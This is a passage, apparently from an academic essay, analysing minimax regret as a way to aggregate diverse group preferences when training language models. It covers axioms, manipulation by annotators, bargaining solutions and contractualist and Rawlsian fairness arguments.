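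In decision theory, the axiom of column duplication captures insensitivity to size by requiring that adding a copy of an existing column change nothing. Minimax regret satisfies it because repeating an entry can't change the maximum, so splitting a group into identical halves has no effect. Averaging with one vote per group violates the axiom, as the earlier example with three copies of group A showed. Averaging over people is unaffected by splitting a group, since the halves share the original weight, but it gives a group more weight as the group grows.

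### How an unchosen response changes the choice

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding or removing options not change how a rule ranks the others. Minimax regret violates this, as noted in the previous section. For example, adding a response U worth 1 to A, 1 to B and 8 to C changes how the rule ranks the other responses.

| Response | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C without U | Regret of C with U | Largest regret without U | Largest regret with U |
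|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | **3** | 6 |
| R | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | **5** |
| S | 6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| T | 9 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| U | 9 | 8 | – | 0 | – | 9 |

C's ceiling rises from 4 to 8, which adds 4 to C's regret under each of the old responses. The rule now picks R instead of Q, although nobody has changed their mind about either response and the rule never picks U.

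If the policy may randomise, the best lottery does include U. But randomising doesn't restore independence. A weaker version of U, worth only 5 to C, has zero probability in the best lottery, yet adding it to the options changes that lottery from 87.5% Q and 12.5% P to 62.5% Q, 25% R and 12.5% P.

Whoever controls the list of candidates therefore has considerable power over which one wins. With single responses, adding one worth 15 to A and nothing to B or C makes P win. Adding one worth 17 to B alone makes T win, and adding one worth 10 to C alone makes S win. The rule doesn't choose the added response in any of these cases. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves more generally that any option that is best in some scenario can become the minimax regret choice once someone adds a suitable option. It also proves that every rule based on regrets violates independence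 unless it reduces to a weighted average.

No fixed ranking of responses can therefore represent the rule. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes this point about a player who minimises regret and whose choice between two actions changes when a third is removed. A reward model gives each response a fixed score, so it also ranks them in a fixed order. If it scores Q above R, it will be wrong when U is available, and if it scores R above Q, it will be wrong when U is not.

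The rule does satisfy a weaker axiom, independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) lists it among Jörg Stoye's axioms for minimax regret. For groups, it means that adding a response can change the ranking of the existing responses only if the new one is some group's sole favourite. Any other new response leaves each group's maximum utility unchanged, so the regrets of the existing responses stay the same.

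People fail even this weaker test. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung recount, 36% of people chose a good pen over six dollars. When the experimenters also offered an inferior pen, the share rose to 46%. Adding an inferior option like this does not change the choice under minimax regret.

The rule is also robust to near-copies. If every group's reward for a new response is within ε of its reward for an existing one, no group's ceiling rises by more than ε, so no group's regret does either. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training lacks this property. According to Halpern and colleagues, adding paraphrases of one answer can change the rewards of unrelated answers, because the Borda score counts how many rivals a response beats. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this robustness is a practical advantage, but a developer loses part of it when they use Bradley–Terry training to fit the reward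 of a group whose members disagree.

### Why some axiom has to go

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, which appeared in print in 1954, studied rules for choosing without probabilities by means of axioms. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate and extend the results. Translated to groups, their theorem concerns rules that

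- rank all the policies completely and consistently,
- treat groups alike and ignore duplicate groups,
- prefer a policy that is better for every group,
- respond continuously to changes in utility, and
- rank an even mixture of two equally good policies at least as high as either.

Minimax regret is the only such rule that is also unaffected by responses that are nobody's sole favourite and by adding a constant to all of one group's utilities. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call this last property bonus invariance, meaning that a bonus one receives regardless of the choice should not affect the choice.

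The proof uses bonus invariance to make all the ceilings equal. In the running example, without U, the ceilings are 10, 9 and 4, so adding 1 to all of B's utilities and 6 to all of C's makes every ceiling 10. The lowest adjusted utilities are then 3 under P, 7 under Q, 6 under R, 4 under S and 1 under T. Each is 10 minus the largest regret, so minimax regret is equivalent to max-min on the adjusted utilities. The rest of the proof follows Milnor's argument for max-min. By equal treatment, only the collection of numbers matters, not who has which. Duplication and unanimity then reduce the collection to its highest and lowest members, and the condition on mixtures removes the highest.

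Puppe and Schlag add the condition that the groups' possible utilities must overlap. If every utility possible for C were lower than every utility possible for A, equal treatment would never require comparing the two groups, and a rule that ignored one of them could satisfy every axiom.

With full independence of irrelevant alternatives in place of the weaker version, the same list of axioms leads to max-min, which violates bonus invariance, so no rule can satisfy both along with the rest of the list. This is the strongest reply to the charge of menu dependence. Comparisons don't determine the constants in each group's rewards, so a developer who gives up bonus invariance lets arbitrary constants affect the result. A developer who keeps it has to give up either full independence, as minimax regret does, or insensitivity to group size, as averaging over people does.

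Herman Chernoff criticised minimax regret in 1954 for violating independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) replies that the violation never leads to a dominated choice, so it is no good reason to dismiss the rule. This answers only part of the criticism, because an undominated choice can still depend on options that ought to be irrelevant.

The better defence is that U is relevant. When U becomes available, C gives up 6 under Q instead of 2, and a rule meant to consider what each group loses should reflect that change. Sprumont (2012), in *On relative egalitarianism*, gives a more general argument. Suppose two people disagree about a and b, and nothing distinguishes their claims, so society should be indifferent. Then a third option, c, becomes available. The person who prefers a likes c least, and the other person likes it most. Now b is a compromise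 between a and c, and it is reasonable to prefer it to a. Anyone who values compromise must therefore let the ranking of a and b depend on what else is available.

This defence depends on which options count as available. Sprumont restricts the set to options that are feasible and ethically acceptable, and calls drawing its boundary a fundamental ethical issue. A response that a language model's developer would never allow should not raise the maximum used to calculate a group's regret. If U were an insult to A and B that C enjoyed, the move from Q to R would compensate C for losing something it had no claim to.

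Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats failures of independence as the sign that a person perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without definite probabilities. When the rule is applied to groups, such failures are instead the sign that the groups conflict. If the groups' utilities differ only by constants, all their regrets are equal and the rule picks the response that everyone likes best, so independence holds.

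### Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule using only rankings of three or more options can accept every combination of rankings, respect unanimity, satisfy independence and avoid dictatorship. Minimax regret avoids this impossibility by using the sizes of utility differences and by giving up independence, though either would be enough. Averaging, for example, avoids it while keeping independence, because it uses utility differences.

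John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem is harder to reconcile with the rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite it as their reason for considering only weighted sums of utilities. According to the theorem, if social preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Minimax regret meets the indifference condition, because two policies that give every group the same utility also give it the same regret. Since minimax regret does not rank lotteries by a weighted sum, it must break an axiom of expected utility.

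The rule departs from expected utility maximisation whenever it strictly prefers a coin toss between two options to either option. Suppose two groups have opposite preferences between X and Y, and each has a regret of 4 if it gets the option it likes less. The largest regret is 4 under either X or Y, but only 2 under a coin toss between them, so the rule prefers the toss. A society that maximised expected utility would be indifferent between X and Y, so it couldn't prefer the toss to both.

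The previous section showed that the best lottery under each rule is also the best under some weighted average. Harsanyi's theorem still doesn't cover the rule, because the theorem's weights stay the same from one choice to the next. In the running example, minimax regret gives A, B and C weights of 0.63, 0.38 and 0. Adding U changes these weights to 0.38, 0.13 and 0.50.

Peter Diamond in 1967 and Amartya Sen in 1970 objected that, under Harsanyi's theory, a society has no reason to toss a coin, even though the coin gives both sides a chance. The usual reply is that one side still loses once the coin has landed. That reply is weaker for a language model, because the model answers similar questions many times and the lottery divides those answers between the groups.

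Minimax regret can choose a poor compromise when the policy can't randomise. Suppose option a is worth 10 to one group and 0 to the other, option b is the reverse, and option c is worth 1 to each. The rule picks c because its largest regret is 9, compared with 10 for a or b, even though c has only a fifth of their total utility. A coin toss between a and b gives each group an expected utility of 5, so allowing lotteries removes the problem.

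### Manipulation

If an available option can raise a group's ceiling, a false claim about how much the group values that option can raise it too. If group C actually values option U at 4, which is no more than it values S, the rule picks Q.

| Value that C claims for U | Response chosen | True utility of C | Utility of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the truth) | Q | 2 | 7 |
| 8 | R | 3 | 6 |
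| 10 | S | 4 | 4 |

C can thus obtain its favourite response by lying about a different one, U. If C claims that U is worth more than 13, the rule picks U, which is worse for A and B and no better for C. Members of C can easily tell this lie through comparisons. Honest members would choose U over S half the time, and choosing U 98% of the time is enough for the developer to learn a value of 8. C's small size does not prevent this, whereas under averaging C would have to claim that S was worth more than 39 before S overtook P.

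A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for diverse preferences are not strategyproof, including one that maximises the lowest group utility. They also construct a case in which a single dishonest annotator almost completely ruins the policy learned by a method that maximises average utility. The annotator exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about, and so gains influence over the features that do matter.

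However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best average utility. They map the training problem onto an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In their version of it, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter works badly when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and choosing between two options works badly when nobody likes either.

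One approximately strategyproof method estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature and takes the median for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. An annotator whose weight is already above the median can't move it by exaggerating that weight. Under extra assumptions, including that policies can adjust the average of each feature separately, annotators gain less from lying as they label more examples, and the policy approaches the highest average utility as the numbers of annotators and examples grow. But a median is insensitive to how far a minority's preferences lie from the majority's, which worst-group regret depends on.

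According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, every strategyproof method in effect gives each participant the best item on a menu of possible model behaviours that the participant's own report can't change. Minimax regret doesn't do this, because C's claim about U changes the outcome among the other responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a family of methods called voting by issues is strategyproof. In these methods, participants vote between two responses to each query, and more votes for a response never make it less likely. Only the direction of a preference counts, so participants can't gain by exaggerating its strength.

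Random dictatorship belongs to this family, as does the special case of pooled RLHF discussed earlier, in which annotators always choose their favourite. This is compatible with the negative results of Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose annotators can also signal how strong their preferences are.

In the running example, a random dictatorship that gives each group an equal chance of choosing the answer gives P, T and S a third of the time each. The regrets are 5 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so the largest regret is nearly twice that of the best lottery, 2.625. As noted in the discussion of pooling, random dictatorship can lose an unlimited share of average utility. A short argument shows that every strategyproof rule has the same weakness when judged by worst-group regret.

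When two groups have opposite preferences between two responses, a strategyproof rule must choose the first response with a probability p that doesn't depend on how strongly the groups say they feel. Otherwise each group would report whatever strength suited it best. If the first group's stake is a and the second's is 1, the best lottery gives each group a regret of a/(a + 1), which is less than 1. The strategyproof rule gives the first group a regret of a(1 − p), which grows without limit as a grows unless p = 1. If p = 1, the second group's regret grows without limit as its own stake grows.

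A developer who uses minimax regret therefore has to limit exaggeration by other means, such as choosing annotators with no stake in the outcome. The risk is greatest when groups can coordinate and know that their ratings will shape the model.

### Trading across prompts

A group's regret is an average over prompts, so the rule can let a group lose on one prompt and win on another. Suppose two prompts are equally common. Group A has 10 at stake on the first and 2 on the second, and group B has the reverse. If each group gets its way on the prompt that matters more to it, each loses 2 on the other prompt, for an average regret of 1.

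Settling each prompt separately gives a worse result. On the first prompt, the best lottery follows A five times in six, giving both groups a regret of 10 × 2/12, or 1.67. The second prompt is the mirror image, so the average regret is also 1.67. In general, the worst-group regret of a whole policy can't exceed the average of the worst-group regrets on individual prompts, because the largest of several averages is never more than the average of the largest values.

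The drawback is that the rule's answer to one prompt depends on the others. Suppose the second prompt were instead one on which each group has 6 at stake. If it were the only prompt, the rule would flip a fair coin. But because B loses 2 on the first prompt, the rule compensates B by following it on the second prompt two thirds of the time.

Statisticians face the same issue when they choose between fixing a complete plan before seeing the data and deciding after the data arrive. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) characterises a version of minimax regret under which both approaches give the same decisions. The characterisation requires an extra axiom that makes choices separable across possible data. If prompts took the place of data, that axiom would rule out trades between prompts.

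Regret under a trade also depends on how common each type of prompt is. If 90% of questions turn out to be of the second type, A's regret under the trade is 1.8 and B's is 0.2. Separate lotteries would keep both regrets at 1.67 whatever the mix. A developer who can't predict what users will ask may therefore prefer to settle sensitive topics separately.

### Relatives in bargaining theory

Economists were minimising regret across people long before anyone trained a language model. Yu (1973), in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, defined the utopia point, at which everyone gets their best feasible outcome at once. Its coordinates are the ceilings. It is usually out of reach, so Yu's compromise solutions come as close to it as possible, according to some measure of distance. A standard choice of distances is

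(R₁^p + … + R_K^p)^(1/p)

where Rₖ is the regret of party k. Apart from the weights for group size, minimising this gives the regret family of the previous section, with p in place of α, so it too runs from maximising total utility to minimax regret. Freimer and Yu (1976), in *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, interpret a small p as emphasising the utility of the group as a whole.

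The equal-loss solution requires everyone's regret to be equal. According to *The Equal Loss Choice Function Revisited*, it belongs to Yu's class, and Youngsub Chun gave the first complete axioms for it in 1988. With two groups and lotteries, it coincides with minimax regret. With three groups, it can be wasteful. In the running example, the lottery that minimizes worst-group regret leaves A and B with a regret of 2.625 and C with 2.125. Making the three equal would raise C's regret by 0.5 and benefit nobody. *The lexicographic equal-loss solution* (Chun and Peters, 1992) studies the refinement that applies the lexicographic comparison described above.

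*Axiomatizations of the equal-loss and weighted equal-loss bargaining solutions* (2017) derives the two-person solution from Pareto optimality, symmetry, a monotonicity condition and concavity. Concavity usually means that nobody gets less from settling two problems together than the average of what they would get from settling each separately. The two-prompt example fits this, since both groups gained from the trade.

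In bargaining theory, a solution is individually rational if it leaves nobody worse off than they would be if the parties failed to agree. *A note on the equal-loss principle for bargaining problems* (Herrero and Marco Gil, 1992) points out that the equal-loss solution isn't individually rational in general. Minimax regret isn't either. Here, failing to agree means keeping the starting model. If that model always gave S, C would have a utility of 4, and training by minimax regret would lower it to about 1.9. A developer can prevent this by considering only policies that leave every group at least as well off as the starting model does, but in this example S is the only such policy.

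Kalai and Smorodinsky's 1975 solution, the best-known one that uses ceilings, gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain over the disagreement outcome. If disagreement is worth zero to everyone, this equalises relative regret. Nakamura shows that when lotteries are available, their solution selects the same outcomes as maximising the lowest ratio of utility to ceiling, apart from how it handles ties. His axioms require independence only between problems in which each person's ceiling stays the same, so they avoid the conflict that U creates.

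Nakamura divides by the ceiling because ceilings may reflect effort. If two people had the same talents and opportunities, the more productive one could deserve more. This reasoning is hard to apply to language model users, whose ceilings depend on their tastes and on what the developer can build.

Sprumont's relative egalitarianism is the lexicographic version of regret divided by range. Its axioms include equal treatment, strong Pareto and a preference for compromise. The last of these says that if everyone ranks c between a and b, society should rank c no lower than the worse of the two. Minimax regret satisfies this axiom too, because no group's regret under c can exceed the larger of its regrets under a and b.

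Sprumont also requires that new options not affect the ranking unless they change someone's best or worst outcome. He sees no compelling ethical reason for this and defends it mainly as convenient. It is convenient for a developer too, who has to recalculate only when a new response changes someone's best or worst outcome. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to supply the ethical reasons that these axioms leave open by building a theory of morality on a close relative of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

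## Is it fair to minimise the largest group loss?

Axioms describe how a rule behaves, but they don give the people who do badly under it a reason to accept the result. Several moral theories are meant to provide such reasons. In the ones closest to minimax regret, a choice must be justifiable to whoever has the strongest complaint against it.

### Regret as a complaint

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out this approach, known as contractualism, in the essay *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982). In Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. You can't reasonably reject a rule for burdening you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. If we measure burdens by regret, this reasoning leads to minimax regret, because under any other policy some group loses at least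 as much as the worst-hit group does under the minimax policy.

Scanlon thinks two things strengthen a person's objection: how badly off they would be in absolute terms, and how much better off they could have been. Regret measures only the second. A group that gets 2 out of a possible 4 has the same regret as one that gets 92 out of a possible 94.

Voorhoeve, in *Should Losses Count*, combines the two. He replaces a person's well-being u by its moral value v(u), where v rises more and more slowly as u grows, so that the same gain matters more to someone who has little. Then

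complaint = v(the most the person could have had) − v(what the person gets)

In his example, a council can either improve a park where Bob walks his dog or remove a wall that blocks Ann's sea view. Ann's well-being is 49 if the council improves the park and 79 if it removes the wall, while Bob's is 52 with the park and 48 without the wall. Under max-min, the council improves the park, because removing the wall would leave Bob at 48, the lowest figure. If v is the square root, Ann's complaint against the park is 1.9 and Bob's against removing the wall is 0.3, so the council removes the wall. If Bob's figures were 4 and 0 instead, his complaint would rise to 2.0 and the council would improve the park. Under plain regret, the council removes the wall in both cases, because Ann stands to lose 30 and Bob only 4.

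In the running example, the square root still selects Q, but group C now has the largest complaint against it, 0.59 compared with A's 0.52. If v is the logarithm, a complaint is ln(ceiling/utility), which ranks responses exactly as relative regret does and selects R. So a contractualist who thought that losing half of one's possible well-being is equally serious at every level would minimise relative regret.

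Larry Temkin measures complaints differently. He holds that people can complain of being worse off than others, and one of his measures is how far they fall below the best-off person. Under Q, group C gets 2 while A and B get 7, so C has a complaint of 5 and A and B have none. Only S, which gives every group 4, removes all complaints of this kind. Regret doesn't measure them, because it compares each group's outcome only with other outcomes for the same group.

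In his 1977 lecture *The Justification of Equality*, Nagel looks for the outcome that is "least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable". One of his examples shows how this differs from the similar-sounding rule of minimax regret. A parent can move to a city where a child with a painful handicap would get special treatment, or to a suburb where a healthy sibling would be much happier. Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other child would from the city. Under minimax regret, the parent would therefore choose the suburb, but Nagel considers the worse-off child's needs more urgent, though not necessarily decisive.

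Regret thus captures part of what contractualists mean by a complaint. That part may be enough when the groups are about equally well off, or when the model has little effect on how well off they are overall. It is also the only part we can learn from comparisons, because comparisons don't determine the level of a group's utility.

### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) comes closer to the formula. Gauthier imagines self-interested people who can all gain by cooperating but must agree on how to share the gains. Each starts by claiming the most that cooperation could give them, and then they make concessions. A person's relative concession is

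(claim − outcome) / (claim − starting position)

Gauthier argues that rational bargainers would choose the outcome whose largest relative concession is smallest, since nobody has reason to give up a larger proportion of their possible gain than someone else would have to. As with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, this rule is equivalent to minimising the largest relative regret if every group's starting position is worth zero, and the bargainers then choose R.

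Gauthier's argument is hard to apply to a language model because of the bargain's starting position. As Russell Hardin notes in *Bargaining for Justice*, Gauthier's theory covers only the surplus that people produce by cooperating, and most users of a model have produced nothing together. A group that supplies no training data and has no other model to turn to would contribute little to a bargain and could expect little from it. Scanlon rules out such a bargain, because an agreement that people accept only from a weak bargaining position is not unforced. A developer can borrow the formula, but Gauthier's reason for it applies to groups that others need, which may not include the minorities that worst-group regret is meant to help.

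### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

John Rawls tried to remove bargaining power from the agreement. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their social position, talents or idea of a good life. He argued that they would have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy, so they would judge each arrangement by its worst position, a rule called max-min. This rule leads to his difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

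*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) uses the same device to defend averaging. Harsanyi had published a version of it in 1953, before Rawls. His chooser assumes an equal chance of being each member of society and maximises expected utility, and so picks the arrangement with the highest average utility. In the running example, this chooser has a 70% chance of being in group A and picks P.

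Several of Harsanyi's counterexamples to max-min don't work against minimax regret. In one, a doctor has a single dose of antibiotic for two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Under the difference principle, the doctor gives the dose to the cancer patient, who is worse off but would gain only a few months. In another, society can spend a surplus on advanced teaching for a gifted mathematician or on training that would barely help a severely disabled person, and the difference principle requires the training. Minimax regret favours the healthy patient and the mathematician, as Harsanyi does, because they have more to lose.

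Minimax regret does no better than max-min in Harsanyi's example about risk. Someone in New York has a dull job there and an offer of an excellent one in Chicago, but the flight might crash. Under max-min, they should stay, however unlikely a crash is. Minimax regret gives the same result as long as dying is a greater loss than missing the better job.

Harsanyi argues more generally that people can't avoid using probabilities by refusing to state them. Choosing by max-min amounts to being nearly certain that one will be the worst-off person, and he sees no justification for such pessimism. Minimax regret implies an equally strange belief. In the running example, if the group weights behind its best lottery are read as probabilities, the chooser is certain of not being in group C. Someone who knew that C made up 10% of the population could hardly defend that belief. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's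 version of the veil therefore has good reason to prefer averaging.

Harsanyi and Rawls both ask what a self-interested person would choose without knowing their position. Scanlon argues that this is a different question from what nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose the arrangement with the highest average makes many people slightly better off and a few very badly off. Someone willing to gamble might accept that risk before knowing their position, but those who end up badly off can still object that others gained very little from their misery. Scanlon weighs their losses against what other individuals would have to give up, so their objection doesn't always win. This is closer to comparing regrets than to max-min.

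Harsanyi also appeals to complaints, but on behalf of the better-off. He argues that if people behind the veil gave undue priority to the worst-off, a descendant who went without a life-saving drug as a result would have a legitimate complaint. That complaint is a regret, because it compares what the descendant got with what they could have had. Like Harsanyi's view, minimax regret gives weight to the strength of people's interests, but like Rawls's, it gives no weight to the number of people on each side.

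Rawls applied max-min to primary goods, meaning things that people need whatever their aims, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social basis of self-respect. Some work on language models applies it to satisfied preferences instead. With primary goods, we can use a common measure for everyone without comparing how satisfied they are. In his 1982 essay *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, Rawls adds that citizens can take responsibility for their aims and adjust them to what they can fairly expect.

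*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* keeps to this restriction when it applies the difference principle to AI. It says that inequalities of power and wealth affected by AI should benefit the least advantaged, but doesn't use the principle to decide which group's preferred answer a chatbot should give. Rawls also thought max-min suitable only in special circumstances, one of which is that the alternatives might turn out intolerable, and the choice of a chatbot's tone seldom carries that risk.

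### When many people lose so that a few can gain

The main objection to minimax regret is that it ignores how many people bear a loss. The table shows what happens to 100 people in the running example when the model gives Q instead of P.

| Group | People | Change for each person | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | −3 | −210 |
| B | 20 | +5 | +100 |
| C | 10 | +1 | +10 |

Group A loses 210 units so that B and C can gain 110 in total. The rule's choice would be the same if A had 98 people and B and C had one each, but A would then lose 294 units and B and C would gain 6 in total.

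A contractualist can reply that no single person loses the total of 210. Each member of A loses 3, and each member of B gains 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that on Scanlon's view people may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh a large one.

The usual test is John Taurek's case of a lifeguard who can save five swimmers on one rock or a single swimmer on another, but can't reach both. Each of the six has an equally strong complaint against being left to drown. Under minimax regret with lotteries, the lifeguard tosses a coin, as Taurek recommended, which gives everyone an even chance. Few people seem to agree. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing intensive care for newborns, an overwhelming majority of respondents sent the lifeboat to the larger group.

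Some contractualists try to justify this answer without adding complaints together. One of the five could say that a coin toss would be right if each rock had one swimmer, so tossing a coin here treats the other four as if they were not there. A developer could likewise use numbers to break ties, but the complaints in the choice between P and Q are unequal, so there is no tie to break.

Derek Parfit's cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, are harder to answer. In each case, the interests of one person, Blue, conflict with those of many others. The table applies three rules to these cases, assuming a million others and no lotteries.

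| Choice | Minimax regret | Max-min | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue faces 100 days of pain and the others 10 each. Spare Blue or spare the others? | Blue | Blue | The others |
| Everyone faces 100 days of pain. Spare Blue all of it or spare everyone 10 days? | Blue | Everyone | Everyone |
| Everyone will die at 30. Let Blue live to 70 or everyone live to 35? | Blue | Everyone | Everyone |

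Parfit thinks we should help Blue in the first case and everyone in the other two. Max-min gives all three answers, while minimax regret gives only the first. He concludes that we should help Blue in the first case because of how much worse off Blue would be than the others, not because of how much Blue stands to lose. If he is right, minimax regret protects Blue for the wrong reason.

Voorhoeve describes a case in which minimax regret is worse for every position in society. A disease steadily weakens 900 people spread around an island until they receive treatment, and a doctor can take one of two roads to reach them. On the first road, the doctor reaches the first person after 1 day, the second after 2, and so on up to the last after 900. On the second, the doctor reaches that last person after 2 days and everyone else 2 days later than on the first road. Under minimax regret, the doctor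 takes the second road, because it shortens one person's wait by 898 days and lengthens everyone else's by only 2. But the waits then range from 2 to 901 days instead of 1 to 900, so the wait at every rank, from shortest to longest, is one day longer.

This violates the Anonymous Pareto principle, which prefers one distribution to another if it is better for some position and worse for none, regardless of who occupies each position. Voorhoeve defends the principle for cases where luck decides who could end up where. He is less certain about a variant in which both roads produce the same set of waiting times, and people he discussed it with disagreed. In that variant, one person would save 899 days and 899 people would lose one day each, so the totals are equal and only the concentration of the loss differs.

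A developer may be unable to apply Anonymous Pareto, because it requires comparing utility levels between groups, and learned rewards don't allow that comparison. Violations may also be impossible to detect for this reason, but that wouldn't make them fair.

Even sympathetic philosophers give some weight to the number of people affected. Nagel holds that adding a third, healthy child to his example leaves the handicapped child's needs just as urgent. But he finds it hard to believe that numbers never count, for instance when the choice is between severe hardship for a few and slightly less severe hardship for many. Under David Brink's proposal, as Voorhoeve describes it, many complaints can outweigh a larger one only if they are close to it in size. The largest complaint against P is B's 7, and the largest against Q is A's 3. Under Brink's rule, the choice between P and Q depends on whether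 3 counts as close to 7.

Minimising the average of squared regrets (the α = 2 rule from the earlier comparison) is a smoother compromise. It selects Q when A makes up 70% of the population but P when A makes up 98%. In Parfit's third case, it helps everyone once there are more than 49 others. It still selects the second road on the island, because the square of one 898-day loss is larger than the sum of the squares of 899 two-day losses. Minimising the sum of unsquared regrets would avoid this result, but that is the same as maximising average utility, which makes no use of the idea of a complaint.

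### Expensive, harmful and mistaken preferences

The more a group values its favourite option, the more regret it has under the others. Suppose group B comes to value T at 17 instead of 9. Its regret under Q rises to 10, and minimax regret switches to T, even though T is worth only 1 to each of the other groups. This can happen even if B isn't exaggerating. Because B is a fifth of the population, averaging would switch to T only if B valued it at more than 33.5. Relative regret would switch only if B valued it at more than 70.

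Rawls holds that people are responsible for their expensive tastes, so someone who is miserable without fine wine has no claim to a larger income than someone content with simple food. In an example of Scanlon's that Nagel quotes, a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. His willingness to do this shows how much the monument means to him, but it doesn't make his claim to help with building it as strong as a claim to help with getting food.

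The opposite view is that many strong preferences come from a religion, a first language or a disability, and people can't adjust such preferences to make a model easier to train. Each view seems right about some cases. A blind user who needs pictures described and a user who loves ornate prose may have equally strong preferences, but the blind user has a better claim. A developer who accepts this has to judge how urgent each group's interests are, which preference comparisons don't measure.

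Some preferences seem to deserve no weight. Scanlon counts only legitimate interests, which exclude some things a person may rationally want, and we need moral argument to decide which interests are legitimate. In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi likewise excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice from his average. His averaging rule therefore requires moral judgements about preferences, just as minimax regret does. Scanlon also requires agreement to be informed, which rules out acceptance based on false beliefs, even reasonable ones.

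Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should set a fixed minimum standard before aggregating preferences. A model should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Once it meets this standard, it may adapt to local conventions and to legitimate disagreements, such as how to balance economic growth and conservation. They argue that raters often reward agreement and confident-sounding errors even though people say they want the truth. They also cite large groups whose values a developer would not want a model to adopt. For example, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment.

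A floor is easy to add to minimax regret, because responses that break it don't count towards any group's ceiling, just as the insult didn't in the discussion of axioms. If T were a falsehood that B wanted to hear, excluding it would lower B's ceiling to 7, and Q would win however much B wanted T.

The floor would not catch every harmful preference. Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as always satisfying the constraints, so the floor would allow a model to refuse one group's harmless questions because another group enjoys the refusals. To prevent this, the developer would have to disregard the preference itself. Physical punishment of children is another problem because, as Kazeev and Phan note, it remains lawful at home in over 130 jurisdictions. Lawfulness alone wouldn't stop a model from recommending it there. They could appeal to evidence that it harms children, but the floor would then include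 a judgement about harm as well as the four standards they list.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to aggregation itself. They argue that standard methods overlook that human values are contested, and confuse judgements about a particular norm with all-things-considered preferences. For example, someone may prefer a flattering medical answer and still judge that a medical assistant should not flatter. They propose that the people concerned agree on norms for each kind of AI system, instead of fitting one powerful system to everyone's preferences.

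This criticism applies to minimax regret as much as to averaging, since both start from preferences. Kazeev and Phan reply that a negotiation among people with harmful values could end up endorsing those values, so they prefer fixed standards to a procedure. Both proposals could be combined with minimax regret. Agreed norms and a floor would determine which policies are acceptable, and minimax regret would be used to choose among those policies on matters such as style, where there may be no norm to agree on. This is a much narrower use of the rule than settling conflicts of value in general.

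### Whose complaint is it?

Contractualist complaints belong to individuals, but worst-group regret uses group averages. Suppose all 70 members of group A get a utility of 10 from P. Under Q, 60 of them get 8 and the other ten get 1. The group's average is 7 and its regret is 3, as in the running example, but ten people, as many as there are in group C, have lost 9 each. The rule counts their losses only as part of the group's average.

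Nagel notes the same feature in Rawls's theory, which compares social classes by their average expectations. Averaging hides conflicts within a class, so the number of people on each side matters within classes but not between them. Minimax regret oddly lets nine members of a group outvote the tenth but doesn't let nine groups outvote another group. The problem is serious in practice because most disagreement in the rating studies described earlier lay within demographic groups.

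Treating each person as a group would satisfy the contractualist, but it would make the result depend on whichever individual had the most extreme or least reliably measured preferences. In his later work, Scanlon considers the reasons anyone in a certain position would have, such as being in pain or depending on a promise, rather than each person's particular tastes. This suggests a middle course, which is to group people by what they have at stake. "Users who need answers in plain language" would be a better group than "users over 55", because its average would hide fewer differences between members.

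### Which principle do people choose for an AI?

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested what people choose when they don't know their own position. In five online studies, 2,508 participants each joined a group of four to harvest trees for a cash bonus. Some fields had many more trees than others, and an AI assistant could help. Each participant decided whether it should help the most disadvantaged players or maximise the total harvest by helping players in the richer fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while others were behind a "veil of ignorance" and did not.

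| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged, behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 |
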